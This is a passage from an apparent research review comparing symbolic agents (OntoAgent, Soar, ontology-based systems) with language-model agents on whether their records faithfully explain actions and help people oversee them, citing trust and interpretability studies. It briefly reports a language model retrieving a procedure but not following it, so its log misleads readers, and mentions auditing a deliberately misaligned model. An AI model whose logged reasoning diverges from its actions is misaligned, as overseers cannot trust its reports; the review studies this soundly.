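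This catches impossible values but not misreadings that produce a valid program. For example, the parser could misread "make it at 8", which probably means the morning for a business meeting and the evening for a dance party. Before adding a new event to the calendar, the assistant shows the user a card with the details and asks whether it looks right. This is a good check on an opaque translator because users can judge the interpretation without knowing how the parser arrived at it. Confirming every action would be tiresome, though, with an agent that takes hundreds of small steps.

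To train and test the parser, Andreas and colleagues collected 41,517 dialogues and had annotators write a program for every request. On the test set, the parser produced exactly the right program 66.5% of the time. When they removed `refer` and `revise` and trained the parser to write out every computation in full, its accuracy fell to 60.6%. On requests that referred back to earlier ones, it fell from 57.4% to 46.5%. The symbols people choose therefore still affect how well a learned translator works, and programs that follow the structure of the sentence are easier to learn.

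Exact matching is a harsh standard. Andreas and colleagues examined 100 of the parser's errors and found that 15 of its programs were acceptable alternatives and three of the reference programs were wrong. Most of the rest were real mistakes:

- In 21 cases, the parser left out part of the request.
- In another 21, it handled a name or other detail wrongly, and seven of these programs contained something the user had never mentioned.
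- In 22, it misjudged whether the assistant could handle the request at all, or gave the wrong message about it.
- In eight, its interpretation fitted the words but not the context.

A reader could find most of these mistakes by comparing the program with the sentence, a check that isn't possible with a model that goes straight from words to actions. The parser was a small network by today's standards, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate a current language model could be in its place.

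The approach attracted a modest following. *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design* (2022) introduced simpler annotations and an open implementation, and argues that such systems deserve more attention from researchers. *Dataflow Dialogue Generation* (Meron and Guimarães, 2023) added a simulated user so that the software could produce both sides of a conversation.

### A Soar agent that checks the model's suggestions

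The dataflow assistant has little knowledge of its own for checking the parser's output. An agent built on the cognitive architecture Soar has more, with separate memories for facts, past events and skills, and it can compare a language model's suggestion with what it knows about the room.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a kitchen robot of this kind. A Soar agent controls the robot and uses a language model to translate what people say or to supply common sense. In August 2025, Lindes and Skiker tried out the language model's part with ChatGPT and a simulated kitchen.

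In one trial, researchers gave ChatGPT a list of which objects were next to which, in several formats, and asked it which cabinet or drawer a phrase referred to. They tested ten phrases with eight versions of the prompt, and ChatGPT answered correctly 55 times out of 80. It always found "the cabinet below the sink", but it found "the second cabinet to the left of the microwave" in only two of the eight versions. The list stated that Cabinet14 was to the left of the microwave and Cabinet7 was to the left of Cabinet14, so a very simple program could have found the answer in two steps.

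Lindes and Skiker conclude that the language model should only translate the phrase into logical operations, such as "go one cabinet to the left, twice", and the Soar agent should carry them out. Newer models would probably do better on the original test, but the proposal would still make the agent easier to inspect. If the robot opened the wrong cabinet, a person could see whether the model had mistranslated the phrase or the list of neighbours was wrong.

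In another trial, ChatGPT's translation lost a detail. Lindes and Skiker asked it to rewrite a recipe for scrambled eggs using only commands the agent could easily understand. On the third attempt it produced 28 short commands with no extra comments. The recipe called for a pinch of salt, which ChatGPT translated as "Pick up salt" and then "Put down salt in bowl". The agent can parse both commands, but a robot that followed them literally might put the whole salt shaker in with the eggs. The allowed commands could not express a pinch, and nothing in the output shows that ChatGPT left out the amount.

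ChatGPT also suggested storing potatoes in the fridge and listed a house plant under perishable food. Lindes and Skiker propose that the agent check such advice against its memory of where it has seen the object, or ask the user, but they didn't test this.

An earlier project, described in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024), tested a similar kind of checking with a simulated Soar robot that had to learn where to put things. For each object, GPT-3 suggested many possible goals, such as putting a mug in the dishwasher. The agent then simulated adopting each goal and checked whether it could parse the sentence, see the objects mentioned and do what the goal required. If GPT-3 suggested putting the dish rack in the cabinet, the agent would reply that the rack was not "grabbable" and ask for new suggestions. GPT-4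 chose among the goals that passed. Kirk and colleagues compared this method, which they call STARS, with a baseline that simply used GPT-3's most probable answer.

| Task | Objects | Suggestions the robot couldn't use | Completed, baseline | Completed, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 35 | over 70% | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Put away groceries | 15 | 58% | 66.7% | 94.4% |
| Organise an office | 12 | 85% | 35.7% | 92.9% |

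Checking was essential to the improvement. When the agent collected more suggestions but didn't check them, it did no better than the baseline, and in the office it did worse. The full method used more than three times as many tokens in the kitchen. Kirk and colleagues ran most of the comparisons only once, but ten runs of the full method gave very similar results.

When a user was available to approve goals, the robot completed every task with either method, but STARS required less instruction. Tidying the kitchen took 403 words with the baseline, because users often had to state the goal themselves. With STARS it took 127, mostly because users could answer yes or no.

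The agent's checks could show that a goal was impossible but not that it was undesirable. A symbolic check can only use distinctions that the agent represents. The researchers had decided that dishes on the kitchen table were dirty, but the robot couldn't tell a dirty mug from a clean one, so it had no grounds to object to putting a dirty mug in the cupboard. When the researchers added this assumption and a few similar ones to GPT-4's instructions, completion in the kitchen rose to 92.5%.

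A person reading the record of such a run could see each suggestion and why the agent rejected it. But GPT-4 makes the final choice by returning the number of an item on a list, without giving reasons, so the most important decision about the mug may be the hardest to explain.

However, the robot makes that choice only once for each kind of situation. After it succeeds, it stores what it has learned, and when Kirk and colleagues gave it the same tasks again, it completed them all without a language model. An investigator asking why it put a mug in the cupboard on its fiftieth run could examine the stored goal and procedure. The opaque step would be in the original lesson, where a user had the chance to approve the goal before the robot adopted it.

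Other researchers put the language model at different points in a symbolic system. Lawley and MacLellan (2024), in *VAL*, use it only for specific jobs inside a system that learns tasks from a person's instructions. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024), in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, use it to turn an English description of a type of problem into a partly formal specification for an existing reasoning system. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), a language model writes Soar's rules, and Soar runs them so that a second component can critique the results. *NL2GenSym* notes that earlier proposals for combining language models with Soar had little experimental support. A model that writes rules in advance is easier to supervise than one that makes decisions during the task, because people can read the rules before the agent uses them.

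### Ontologies for language-model agents

The two designs above tightly limit the language model's role. A language model can also run the agent, with an ontology used to inform or restrict it. Informing the model and restricting it have very different consequences for transparency.

Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, present an ontology that can be used in either way. It describes an agent's mental states, following the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that people act on intentions formed from their beliefs and desires. The designers began with 18 questions the ontology should be able to answer, including which beliefs led to a desire, what triggered a mental process and what goal a plan serves. An investigator would ask much the same questions about a robot's strange behaviour.

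Zuppiroli and colleagues give the ontology to a language model to see whether it helps the model detect contradictions and write coherent descriptions of mental states. In separate experiments, they connect the ontology to SEMAS, a rule-based reasoning platform that converts statements in a standard web format into an agent's beliefs and back.

In SEMAS, the stored beliefs are part of the running agent. A language model with the ontology in its prompt can also write that an agent believes the engine is hot and intends to cool it, and it may use the right categories. But the ontology only gives the model a vocabulary for describing mental states, and doesn't make it act on the beliefs it writes down.

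In *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use an ontology to restrict what an agent can do. Their system, OaK, gives the agent a "kernel" consisting of a schema, which lists the kinds of objects in the task with their properties and relations, and a set of functions that search and filter data about those objects. The agent can reach the data only through these functions.

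Unlike the LEIA ontology, the kernel covers a single task, and language models write it. One model drafts the schema from a description of the task and some examples. HermiT, a program for logical reasoning, then checks the draft for contradictions, such as a rule that makes every restaurant a city. Next, a language model extracts facts from the task's documents, arranges them according to the schema and builds the functions from nine basic operations. The agent attempts some practice tasks, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews the results and suggests repairs. After at most five rounds, OaK freezes the schema and functions and applies them to new tasks.

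In a travel-planning task, an early schema recorded each hotel's price and room type but not its minimum stay or the number of guests it allowed, so the agent could book a cheap hotel that wouldn't accept the group. Claude suggested adding the two properties, then noticed that the function for finding hotels didn't use them yet. The fix to the function adds six lines of code that any programmer can read. HermiT's consistency check is useful, but it couldn't have found this problem, because a schema can omit the minimum stay without contradicting itself.

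OaK had the best overall score on all three benchmarks when the agent's language model was DeepSeek-v4-flash. ReAct is a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Best other method | OaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plans that meet every requirement | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.9% |
| Customer records, business clients | 60.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Customer records, individual clients | 60.9% | 67.3% | 75.2% |
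| Questions that require several tools | 52.0% | 55.0% | 64.6% |

With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, OaK's lead on customer records was larger, but it produced valid travel plans only 19.7% of the time. OaK also lost some individual comparisons. It scored 39.9% on questions about the text of individual clients' records, compared with 43.5% for ReAct. With GPT-4o-mini, it correctly answered 54.4% of questions about Airbnb listings, compared with 72.3% for ReAct.

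The functions seem to account for much of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues removed them and let GPT-4o-mini work with the data directly, its success rate on travel plans fell from 19.7% to 9.9%. This fits the experiments with AMR, since the functions do calculations and filtering that the model would otherwise have to do itself. Part of the gain may also come from Claude's advice during construction, which would make it less clear how much the ontology contributes.

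OaK keeps a good record of how it makes each plan. A person could see which functions the agent called, with what values, and which hotels each filter removed. But language models determine what goes into the functions. If a listing requires a minimum stay of three nights and the model that reads it extracts two, the filter would correctly apply the wrong number, and every later step in the record would look fine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that OaK depends on the quality of this extraction and of the reviewing model.

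The user's request goes through a language model as well. One of the nine basic operations turns the request into values such as a budget or a number of guests, keeping only requirements that the user stated or strongly implied. The model determines what counts as strongly implied. The operation records the evidence for each value, so a reader can compare the model's interpretation with the user's words but cannot see why the model produced that interpretation.

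By October 2026, several groups were trying related designs. *OA-RAG* (2026) combines a language model with formal reasoning over existing ontologies, so it derives some of its conclusions by logic. It reports competitive results with far fewer tokens than methods that give the model ordinary text. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes agents that adjusted the settings of a working industrial plant, with a safety layer between the agents and the equipment. It notes that published results disagree about how much language models gain from knowledge supplied from outside, and that the gain may depend on the model.

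*OntoAct* (2026) partly addresses the problem of the misread hotel listing. It keeps knowledge from reference documents, current observations and the language model's proposals in three separate categories. It records the sources of the document knowledge, and the agent checks the model's proposals against the other two categories. If a wrong statement led to a bad action, an investigator could at least find out whether the statement came from a document, a sensor or the model.

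## Whether the record shows why the agent acted

OntoAct's labels show where a statement came from, but that helps an investigator only if the agent acted on the statement. A log can be readable and complete without having influenced the agent's actions. Supporters of a symbolic core argue that their records avoid this problem because the planner uses the same structure that a person reads. Such a record is faithful by construction, and anyone who doubts that a line mattered can change it and see whether the agent acts differently.

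The design that Oruganti and colleagues describe largely fits this argument. OntoAgent puts its TMRs and VMRs into the situation model, and its planning routines take their information from that model, including when they check a plan's preconditions.

### Changing one value in the engine example

Suppose a developer pauses the ship robot just after Daniel reports the overheating engine and changes one value in the TMR, so that the THEME of OVERHEAT.1 is PUMP.1 instead of ENGINE.1. Suppose also that the ontology gives a worn bearing as the only cause of overheating in pumps. If the record is faithful, the edit should have these effects:

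| Step | Original run | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| TMR | ENGINE.1 is overheating | PUMP.1 is overheating |
| Plan | find causes of OVERHEAT.1 | find causes of OVERHEAT.1 |
| Search result | blocked pipe; thermostat in poor repair | worn bearing |
| Reply to Daniel | two possible causes | one possible cause |
| Search of the service log | engine and thermostat | pump and bearing |

The plan's text stays the same because it refers to OVERHEAT.1, so only someone who follows that link would notice that the plan is now about a pump.

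If the robot still blamed the thermostat, the search evidently didn't depend on which machine was overheating. The line about the engine would be true and readable, but it wouldn't be one of the reasons for the diagnosis. The published trace doesn't settle this. The plan's only instruction is to search the ontology for causes, and nothing else in the scenario overheats, so a search could find the same two causes whether or not it used the machine's identity. Oruganti and colleagues don't report a run with an edited value, so for now the claim of faithfulness rests on their description of the design.

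The role of the two epistemic values of 0.5 in the robot's decisions is more doubtful. If the developer raised the thermostat's value to 0.9, the robot would presumably tell Daniel that the thermostat was probably at fault. But in the published run, Daniel then asks the robot to investigate and it searches the log, which it might also do with a value of 0.9. In that case the value would affect what the robot tells people but not what it does, and readers would be wrong to treat it as a weight in the robot's decisions.

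Editing the English "thoughts" in the inspection panels would not affect OntoAgent's decisions, because it reasons over formal statements that a separate program translates into English. A bug in that program could therefore produce a false account of a sound decision. A developer can test for this by changing a formal value and checking that the English changes with it.

These tests are easier to interpret if the agent is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same result. Any difference after an edit must then come from the edit. Oruganti and colleagues say that OntoAgent is deterministic and conclude that one verified trace fully characterizes the system's behaviour in a given scenario. This is plausible for OntoAgent when it receives identical inputs, but less so for the whole robot. The tactical layer runs at its own speed, and a sensor reading that arrives slightly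 later may count as a different input.

### Replacing the names with codes

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers about "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that describe what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does (as summarized in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's). McDermott objected that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" (quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021), and suggested renaming the loop G0034 to see whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

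*Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, proposes a stricter test, which is whether a stranger could work out what each suggestive name stood for after it was replaced with a random code. According to the essay, the stranger could not, because deleted names "don't grow back".

Here is the robot's thermostat hypothesis before and after such a replacement:

```
MODALITY.2                        G14.2
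   type    EPISTEMIC                 R1   G15
   value   0.5                       R2   0.5
   scope   STATE-OF-REPAIR.1         R3   G16.1
STATE-OF-REPAIR.1                 G16.1
   domain  THERMOSTAT                R4   G17
   range   below 0.7                 R5   below 0.7
```

As with PAY and C-4711, the new names wouldn't affect the agent's behaviour. A stranger could recover some of the old names. The lexicon links the word "thermostat" to G17, because the agent needs that link to understand Daniel, so anyone who looks up G17 there will find the word. In this respect a LEIA does better than one would expect from the essay.

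G16 is harder to interpret. A stranger could find out that it is a scale and that the thermostat scores below 0.7 on it, but not that this score means the thermostat is broken. A comment for human readers in the published trace describes the hypothesis as a broken thermostat, which is a stronger claim than the formal statement. Someone who reads "broken" will expect the robot never to install a thermostat that scores 0.69, but whether the robot would install one depends on how other entries and scripts use the scale.

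The grander names suggest abilities that the demonstrations don't establish, though the functions themselves are useful. HYPOTHESIZE-MECHANICAL-PROBLEM-CAUSE sounds like an engineer's work, but the published plan looks up recorded causes and reports them. Oruganti and colleagues use "metacognitive self-monitoring" to describe the precondition check that made the robot ask what the thermostat looked like. Nirenburg and colleagues write that their language generator can "mindread" its listeners, and their example is that it chooses "north of the couch" for a robot and "behind the couch" for a person.

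McShane and colleagues answer part of this by giving a concept's English name no role in its meaning. Wilks (2008), in *The Semantic Web*, doubts that name and meaning can be separated so cleanly. He argues that people can't interpret AI's formal terms without relying on ordinary language, although AI researchers commonly assume that these terms only look like English and are free of its ambiguity and vagueness. He also argues that the terms often differ from ordinary words only in their capital letters.

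This matters because people write the entries. Someone who adds a cause to OVERHEAT will probably rely on the meaning of the English word. If one engineer has used the concept for machines and another for people on hot days, the robot may infer from "Daniel is overheating" that a pipe is blocked. Wilks suggests deriving ontologies from large collections of text, which would tie each term to how people use words.

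McDermott's objection doesn't undermine the claim that the record is faithful, since the renamed program does the same things for the same reasons. But it does show that a faithful record can mislead a reader who takes the names at face value. A panel could reduce that risk by showing, next to each name, the entries the agent used.

### Can anyone follow a system this large?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questions whether rules are easier to understand than neural networks. Lipton's strictest definition of transparency, simulatability, requires that a person be able to take a model's inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. By that standard, a compact network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

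The LEIA ontology as a whole fails this test. It has about 9,000 concepts with an average of 15 properties each, or about 135,000 entries. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 375 hours, or more than nine working weeks, and would still leave around 30,000 lexicon entries to read. *Language Generation for Broad-Coverage, Explainable Cognitive Systems* describes each concept as having "dozens of properties", which would make the job longer.

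But Lipton also separates the size of a model from the amount of computation behind one result. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each prediction follows a single path through them. The same distinction helps LEIAs, because the thermostat hypothesis seems to depend on a handful of entries that a person could check in minutes. A language model like GPT-3 has no comparable short path, since it uses nearly all of its parameters for every token. Lipton's comparison therefore gives little support to language models, which are not compact. It is a better argument for small networks. A network that recognised engine faults from a few sensor readings might well be easier to study than a LEIA.

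The short path can show why the robot suspected the thermostat, but it doesn't allow anyone to predict what the robot will do with a different problem. Entries also affect one another. Lipton points out that a simple statistical model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes factors such as old age. Similarly, word senses in a lexicon compete, so a new sense of "operation" can change how the agent interprets sentences it used to get right, even if the new entry looks correct by itself.

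Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, suggest that an ontology's structure can help people manage its size. It arranges concepts from general to specific, so software can match the detail of an explanation to the reader. The ship's captain might see that part of the cooling system is in poor repair, while Daniel sees that the part is the thermostat and a developer sees the entry behind the diagnosis. This is a sensible answer to Lipton, though they say that researchers still have to evaluate how well people understand such explanations. But the summarising software may leave out the detail that mattered, and the captain is then relying on an account that the planner never used.

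### Errors that happen before the record begins

Suppose Daniel says "The engine isn't overheating" in a noisy engine room, and the speech recogniser outputs "The engine is overheating". OntoAgent would build a correct TMR of the wrong sentence and begin a pointless diagnosis. The record would still be faithful, since OVERHEAT.1 did cause the diagnosis. But the TMR would not show that the recogniser had transcribed Daniel incorrectly, which is the explanation an investigator wants.

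The record does help to narrow the search. The investigator can compare the TMR with the text of the conversation and, if somebody kept a recording of Daniel's voice, compare the text with the recording. If the TMR matches the text but the text doesn't match the recording, the recogniser made the mistake. Daniel might also spot the error himself, because he knows what he said and one of the panels displays the conversation. When the robot is alone in the ship's stores and misidentifies an object, nobody is there to notice the error.

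Nirenburg and colleagues include speech recognition among the abilities they don't think users need explained. That seems right for everyday use, but after an accident an investigator would at least want to know the recogniser's confidence score and its second-ranked transcription. Designers could attach both to the TMR without explaining how the recogniser works.

OntoAgent can catch some of these errors on its own. For example, if the camera software mislabelled an object as a thermostat, OntoAgent could reject it because its features didn't match Daniel's description. But this requires a second source of information, and in the published scenario the robot has no temperature reading or other evidence to compare with Daniel's report about the engine.

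This gives language models little advantage. A language model that receives text from the same recogniser will receive the same mistakes, and one that processes sound directly may not produce a transcript to check.

### The cause that nobody entered

Omissions are the most troublesome errors in a symbolic record. For example, the robot's list of causes leaves out low coolant. The two listed causes each have a value of 0.5, and these add up to 1, so a reader who takes them for probabilities will conclude that the robot has ruled out every other cause, when it hasn't considered any others. The search also can't distinguish a cause that experts have rejected from one that nobody has entered.

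Some invented numbers show how far off the values could be. Say that out of 100 overheated engines, 40 had low coolant, 30 had a blocked pipe and 30 had a bad thermostat. Each of the robot's hypotheses would then deserve 0.3, not 0.5. One remedy is to reserve part of the total for causes that aren't on the list:

```
value of each listed cause = (1 − u) / n

u = chance that the real cause is missing from the list
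n = number of listed causes, if nothing favours any of them

with u = 0.4 and n = 2:   (1 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.3
```

Estimating u is difficult because developers would need records of past repairs that show how often the real cause was missing from the robot's list.

An omission is harder to notice than a false entry. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients had died less often because they received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who could read that rule would see the danger of using it to decide who needs treatment. But coolant is missing from the list of causes, so the reader has no entry to question. Daniel is a mechanic and would probably think of coolant anyway, but a trainee might stop at the two causes listed.

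The robot probably couldn't fill the gap itself. *Truly Part of You* describes a program that does arithmetic by storing statements such as "seven plus six is thirteen". If someone deletes that statement, the program can't work out the answer. The robot's search seems to have the same weakness. It looks up recorded causes, and no step in the published trace could infer low coolant as a cause from how an engine loses heat.

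In defence of the ontology, a developer who suspects that it lacks a link between low coolant and overheating can find out for certain and add the link if it is missing. A language model might leave low coolant off a list of causes of overheating, yet answer yes when asked whether low coolant is a cause. The model evidently had the information, but the developer still wouldn't know why the list omitted it.

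Language models may omit fewer causes, however. When Oruganti and colleagues replaced OntoAgent with GPT-5 Mini and gave it access to an English version of OntoAgent's procedures, it produced an average of 7.0 hypotheses per trial from general knowledge about engines, compared with OntoAgent's two. They don't report whether low coolant was among the seven, and the six models they tested this way averaged 1.6 unsupported factual claims per trial, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. But it would make sense for developers to ask a language model which causes an ontology lacks, and to have a mechanic check the suggestions before adding them.

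### Locating, correcting and verifying a fault

In a discussion of European rules on automated decisions, Lipton asks for more than faithfulness. A useful explanation should consist of falsifiable claims, and people should be able to contest them and get the decision changed. For an inspector, this means finding a fault, fixing it and checking that the fix worked.

| | Symbolic agent | Language model |
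|---|---|---|
| Locate the fault | Follow the links from the action back to the plan, the TMR and the entries. This finds false entries more easily than recognition errors, omissions or bugs in the code. | Read the written reasoning, which may omit the real cause, or trace the network, which requires access to its internal numbers. |
| Correct it | Edit the entry. | Change the instructions or train the model further. |
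| Verify the correction | Repeat the run and compare the records, then rerun old cases to look for side effects. | Repeat the run many times and estimate how often the fault returns. |

Oruganti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the written procedure for fetching objects in 80% of its trials but followed it in none of them. Anyone reading the log would see the right procedure retrieved before the robot set off and would naturally assume that the robot was following it. They could then correct the procedure without changing what the robot does. OntoAgent builds its plan from the script, so correcting the script changes the plan.

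The same result shows why verification takes longer. Opus had access to the procedures in five trials and looked this one up in four. Oruganti and colleagues had set the models to temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words. Small timing differences in the simulation may explain some of the variation, but a developer couldn't rely on a single successful rerun.

Language models are easier to correct for someone who isn't a developer. Daniel could tell one in his own words to consider low coolant as well, and it would very likely understand him, though the correction might last only for that conversation. With a LEIA, somebody may have to add the concept and its links first, but after that the robot would consider low coolant in every similar diagnosis.

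### An experiment with planted faults

Two experiments would answer most of the remaining questions. The easier one extends the pump example to the whole record. Researchers would change the displayed statements one at a time and count how many changes affected the robot's behaviour, to see how much of the record has no effect. To see how many causes the record misses, they would then alter things that the panels don't display, such as the search code or the settings of the tactical layer, and count how often the behaviour changed while the record stayed the same.

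The other experiment would measure whether a faithful record helps people find faults. An independent team would take a symbolic agent and a language-model agent that did the ship repair job about equally well, and plant the same kinds of fault in both: a false cause, a missing cause, a marker on the wrong object and an error in a procedure. Inspectors who understood engines but didn't know about the faults would get each agent's records and the best available tools. Some agents would have no planted fault, so that false alarms would count against the inspectors. The team would record how long each discovery took, whether the fix worked on new cases and whether it broke anything else.

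Part of this already exists for language models, in the benchmark where automated auditors had to find the problem with a deliberately misaligned model. Oruganti and colleagues tested the robot's behavior but did not measure how quickly people can diagnose its faults.

Inspectors should find the false cause much faster in the symbolic agent. The wrongly placed marker should be about equally hard to find in both. The result for the missing cause is hard to predict, partly because that fault is difficult to plant. Training a language model to forget that low coolant causes overheating may only hide the knowledge, as Shone and Dunlap found with most of the unlearning methods they tested. The false cause would be the most informative comparison, because it should be the easiest kind of fault to find in a symbolic record. If inspectors took as long to find it in the symbolic agent as in the language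 model, the case for symbolic records would be seriously weakened.

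## Whether people understand and oversee the agent better

The inspectors in that experiment would have time to study the records and would know that something might be wrong. But Daniel has an engine to repair and can only glance at the panels between other jobs. A faithful record doesn't help him if he skips it, misreads it or assumes all is well because the record is there.

Oruganti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that human-level explainability is "crucial for establishing trust with humans" and presented HARMONIC as a way to turn general-purpose robots into trusted teammates. Their evidence is a simulated search by a ground vehicle and a drone. Nobody appears to have published a user study of the LEIA panels, so the claim that the panels increase trust is based on demonstrations. The relevant experiments used other systems.

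More trust isn't always better, either. Thomson and Bastian, in *Integrating Cognitive Architectures with Foundation Models*, separate trust, a person's willingness to take a risk by handing over some decisions, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. They cite research in which people trusted AI too little at first and too much once they had more experience with it. Daniel needs to accept the robot's suggestions when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. Some invented numbers show how a display could raise trust and still make him worse at this:

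| | Without panels | With panels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct suggestions | 80% | 90% |
| Accepts wrong suggestions | 40% | 60% |
| Difference | 40 points | 30 points |

A questionnaire would probably count these panels as a success.

### What raises trust in a robot

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing a symbolic panel. The robot in the study opened medicine bottles, some with safety caps, by combining two models learned from 64 human demonstrations. A symbolic planner held a grammar of possible sequences of actions such as grasping, pushing, twisting and pulling. A neural network, the haptic model, predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

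The researchers randomly divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched two videos of the robot with the same bottle, one in which it succeeded and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. The other groups also saw the planner's steps in real time, the gripper forces in real time, both, or a short written summary at the end. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new run without any explanation and repeatedly picked the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%.

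| Explanation | Mean trust | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Planner's steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Gripper forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Both groups that saw the planner's symbolic steps trusted the robot significantly more, and predicted its actions significantly better, than the group given no explanation. Some of the gain in prediction may come from the labels, since the panel labeled pushes on the cap, which are hard to see in a video.

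The written summary was unusual in that it significantly improved prediction but not trust. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust. That seems to me the wrong definition of trust, because a viewer who correctly predicts that the robot will forget to push the cap has understood the robot and has good reason not to trust it.

It's also hard to judge whether 82 was a more sensible trust rating than 72, because the researchers didn't compare the ratings with how often the robot succeeded with that bottle. Every group had seen one success and one failure, and the panel didn't make the robot any better at opening bottles.

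The robot opened bottles about equally often with either of its two models alone, but showing people only the gripper forces didn't significantly raise their trust. They trusted the robot more when they could understand what it showed them. This should worry designers of robots like HARMONIC, whose panels display OntoAgent's reasoning but leave out most of the tactical layer. A clear plan might lead Daniel to trust the arm as well.

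Other studies of robot explanations rely even more on what people say about themselves. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes a robot that answered questions such as why it hadn't left a store while holding everything. Participants rated statements including "I understand how the robot makes decisions". They trusted the explanations under test more than a "surface" version (p = 0.004), but the advantage over a "content" version fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). Such ratings don't measure whether participants actually understood the robot.

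In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had participants supervise a robot while doing a second task. An explanation changed how people behaved at first, but the effect faded over several trials. People's survey answers didn't reflect the changes in their trust, which is a reason to watch behaviour instead.

### The cost of paying attention

Reading a panel takes time away from the job. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. A person and a software agent had to build a four-level house as quickly as possible. Only the person could build, while the agent collected materials and crafted some of the parts.

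The agent used two decision trees with four end points each, one to guess what the person was doing and the other to choose its next action based on that guess. A display of the trees was therefore an accurate record of the agent's decisions, though far smaller than a LEIA's.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each of three displays: no explanation, a short status phrase, or the trees with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers blanked the screen and asked questions. Neither explanation helped people report what was going on, which they could already see. Both helped them understand how the agent was deciding, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do, compared with no explanation.

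In the second experiment, 30 people played the game themselves. Each built the house with three agents that ran the same program, though the players believed the agents were different. Paleja and colleagues split the players into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the house alone.

Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation, but the trees, which improved understanding most, did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and those who saw the agent's guess about them were slower than those who saw only how it chose its own actions. Players still rated the agent with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one with no explanation.

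These groups are small, and the researchers divided them only after seeing the data. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts may have lost time because the agent already did what they expected. The agent also worked properly throughout, so nobody could make up the lost time by spotting a fault. An overheating ship's engine is different, because a wrong repair is much worse than a few minutes spent reading.

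Still, a one-line status seems a better default for Daniel than four panels, with the full trace available when something goes wrong. Thomson and Bastian cite research that similarly suggests people need only a functional explanation of a well-calibrated system (what it is doing and what for), but need a mechanistic one (how it got there) when it makes an error.

### Whether people catch a transparent model's mistakes

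Lost time would be easy to accept if readable systems made people better at catching errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model.

The simplest version of the model priced an apartment by starting from a fixed amount and adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another version used eight features instead of two. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the price it produced. The two versions gave the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments, so almost the only difference between the groups was what they saw on the screen.

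The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula values it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, which is absurd, and anyone who can see the formula can work that out. They scored participants in two ways:

```
m = the model's price
g = the participant's guess at the model's price
p = the participant's own estimate of the true price

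|m − g|   small if the person can predict the model
|m − p|   small if the person follows the model
```

For ordinary apartments, people did well to follow the model, because its prices were more accurate than their own estimates. But for the apartment with three bathrooms, a small difference between the model's price and the person's (|m − p|) meant that the person had accepted an inaccurate price.

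In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. But when its prices were good, they followed them no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

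The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula did no worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, some participants got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again, but with the warning the difference essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself.

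The formula did help the researchers find the mistake. They designed the odd apartments by reading their own model and noticing how much a bathroom added to its predicted price. But they were looking for a weakness and didn't have to price any apartments. Similarly, developers who search a LEIA's ontology for errors might benefit a great deal from its readability, even if mechanics on the job benefit very little.

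The experiments used laypeople and one kind of numerical model, so the result may not carry over to a trace of concepts. Daniel might spot a TMR about the wrong machine more easily than a layperson spots a bad coefficient. The missing coolant is more like the bathrooms. The third experiment suggests asking a trainee for possible causes before showing the robot's list.

A warning about unusual cases would be harder to provide, because OntoAgent's confidence score can miss gaps in its knowledge.

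### Letting a language model shorten the record

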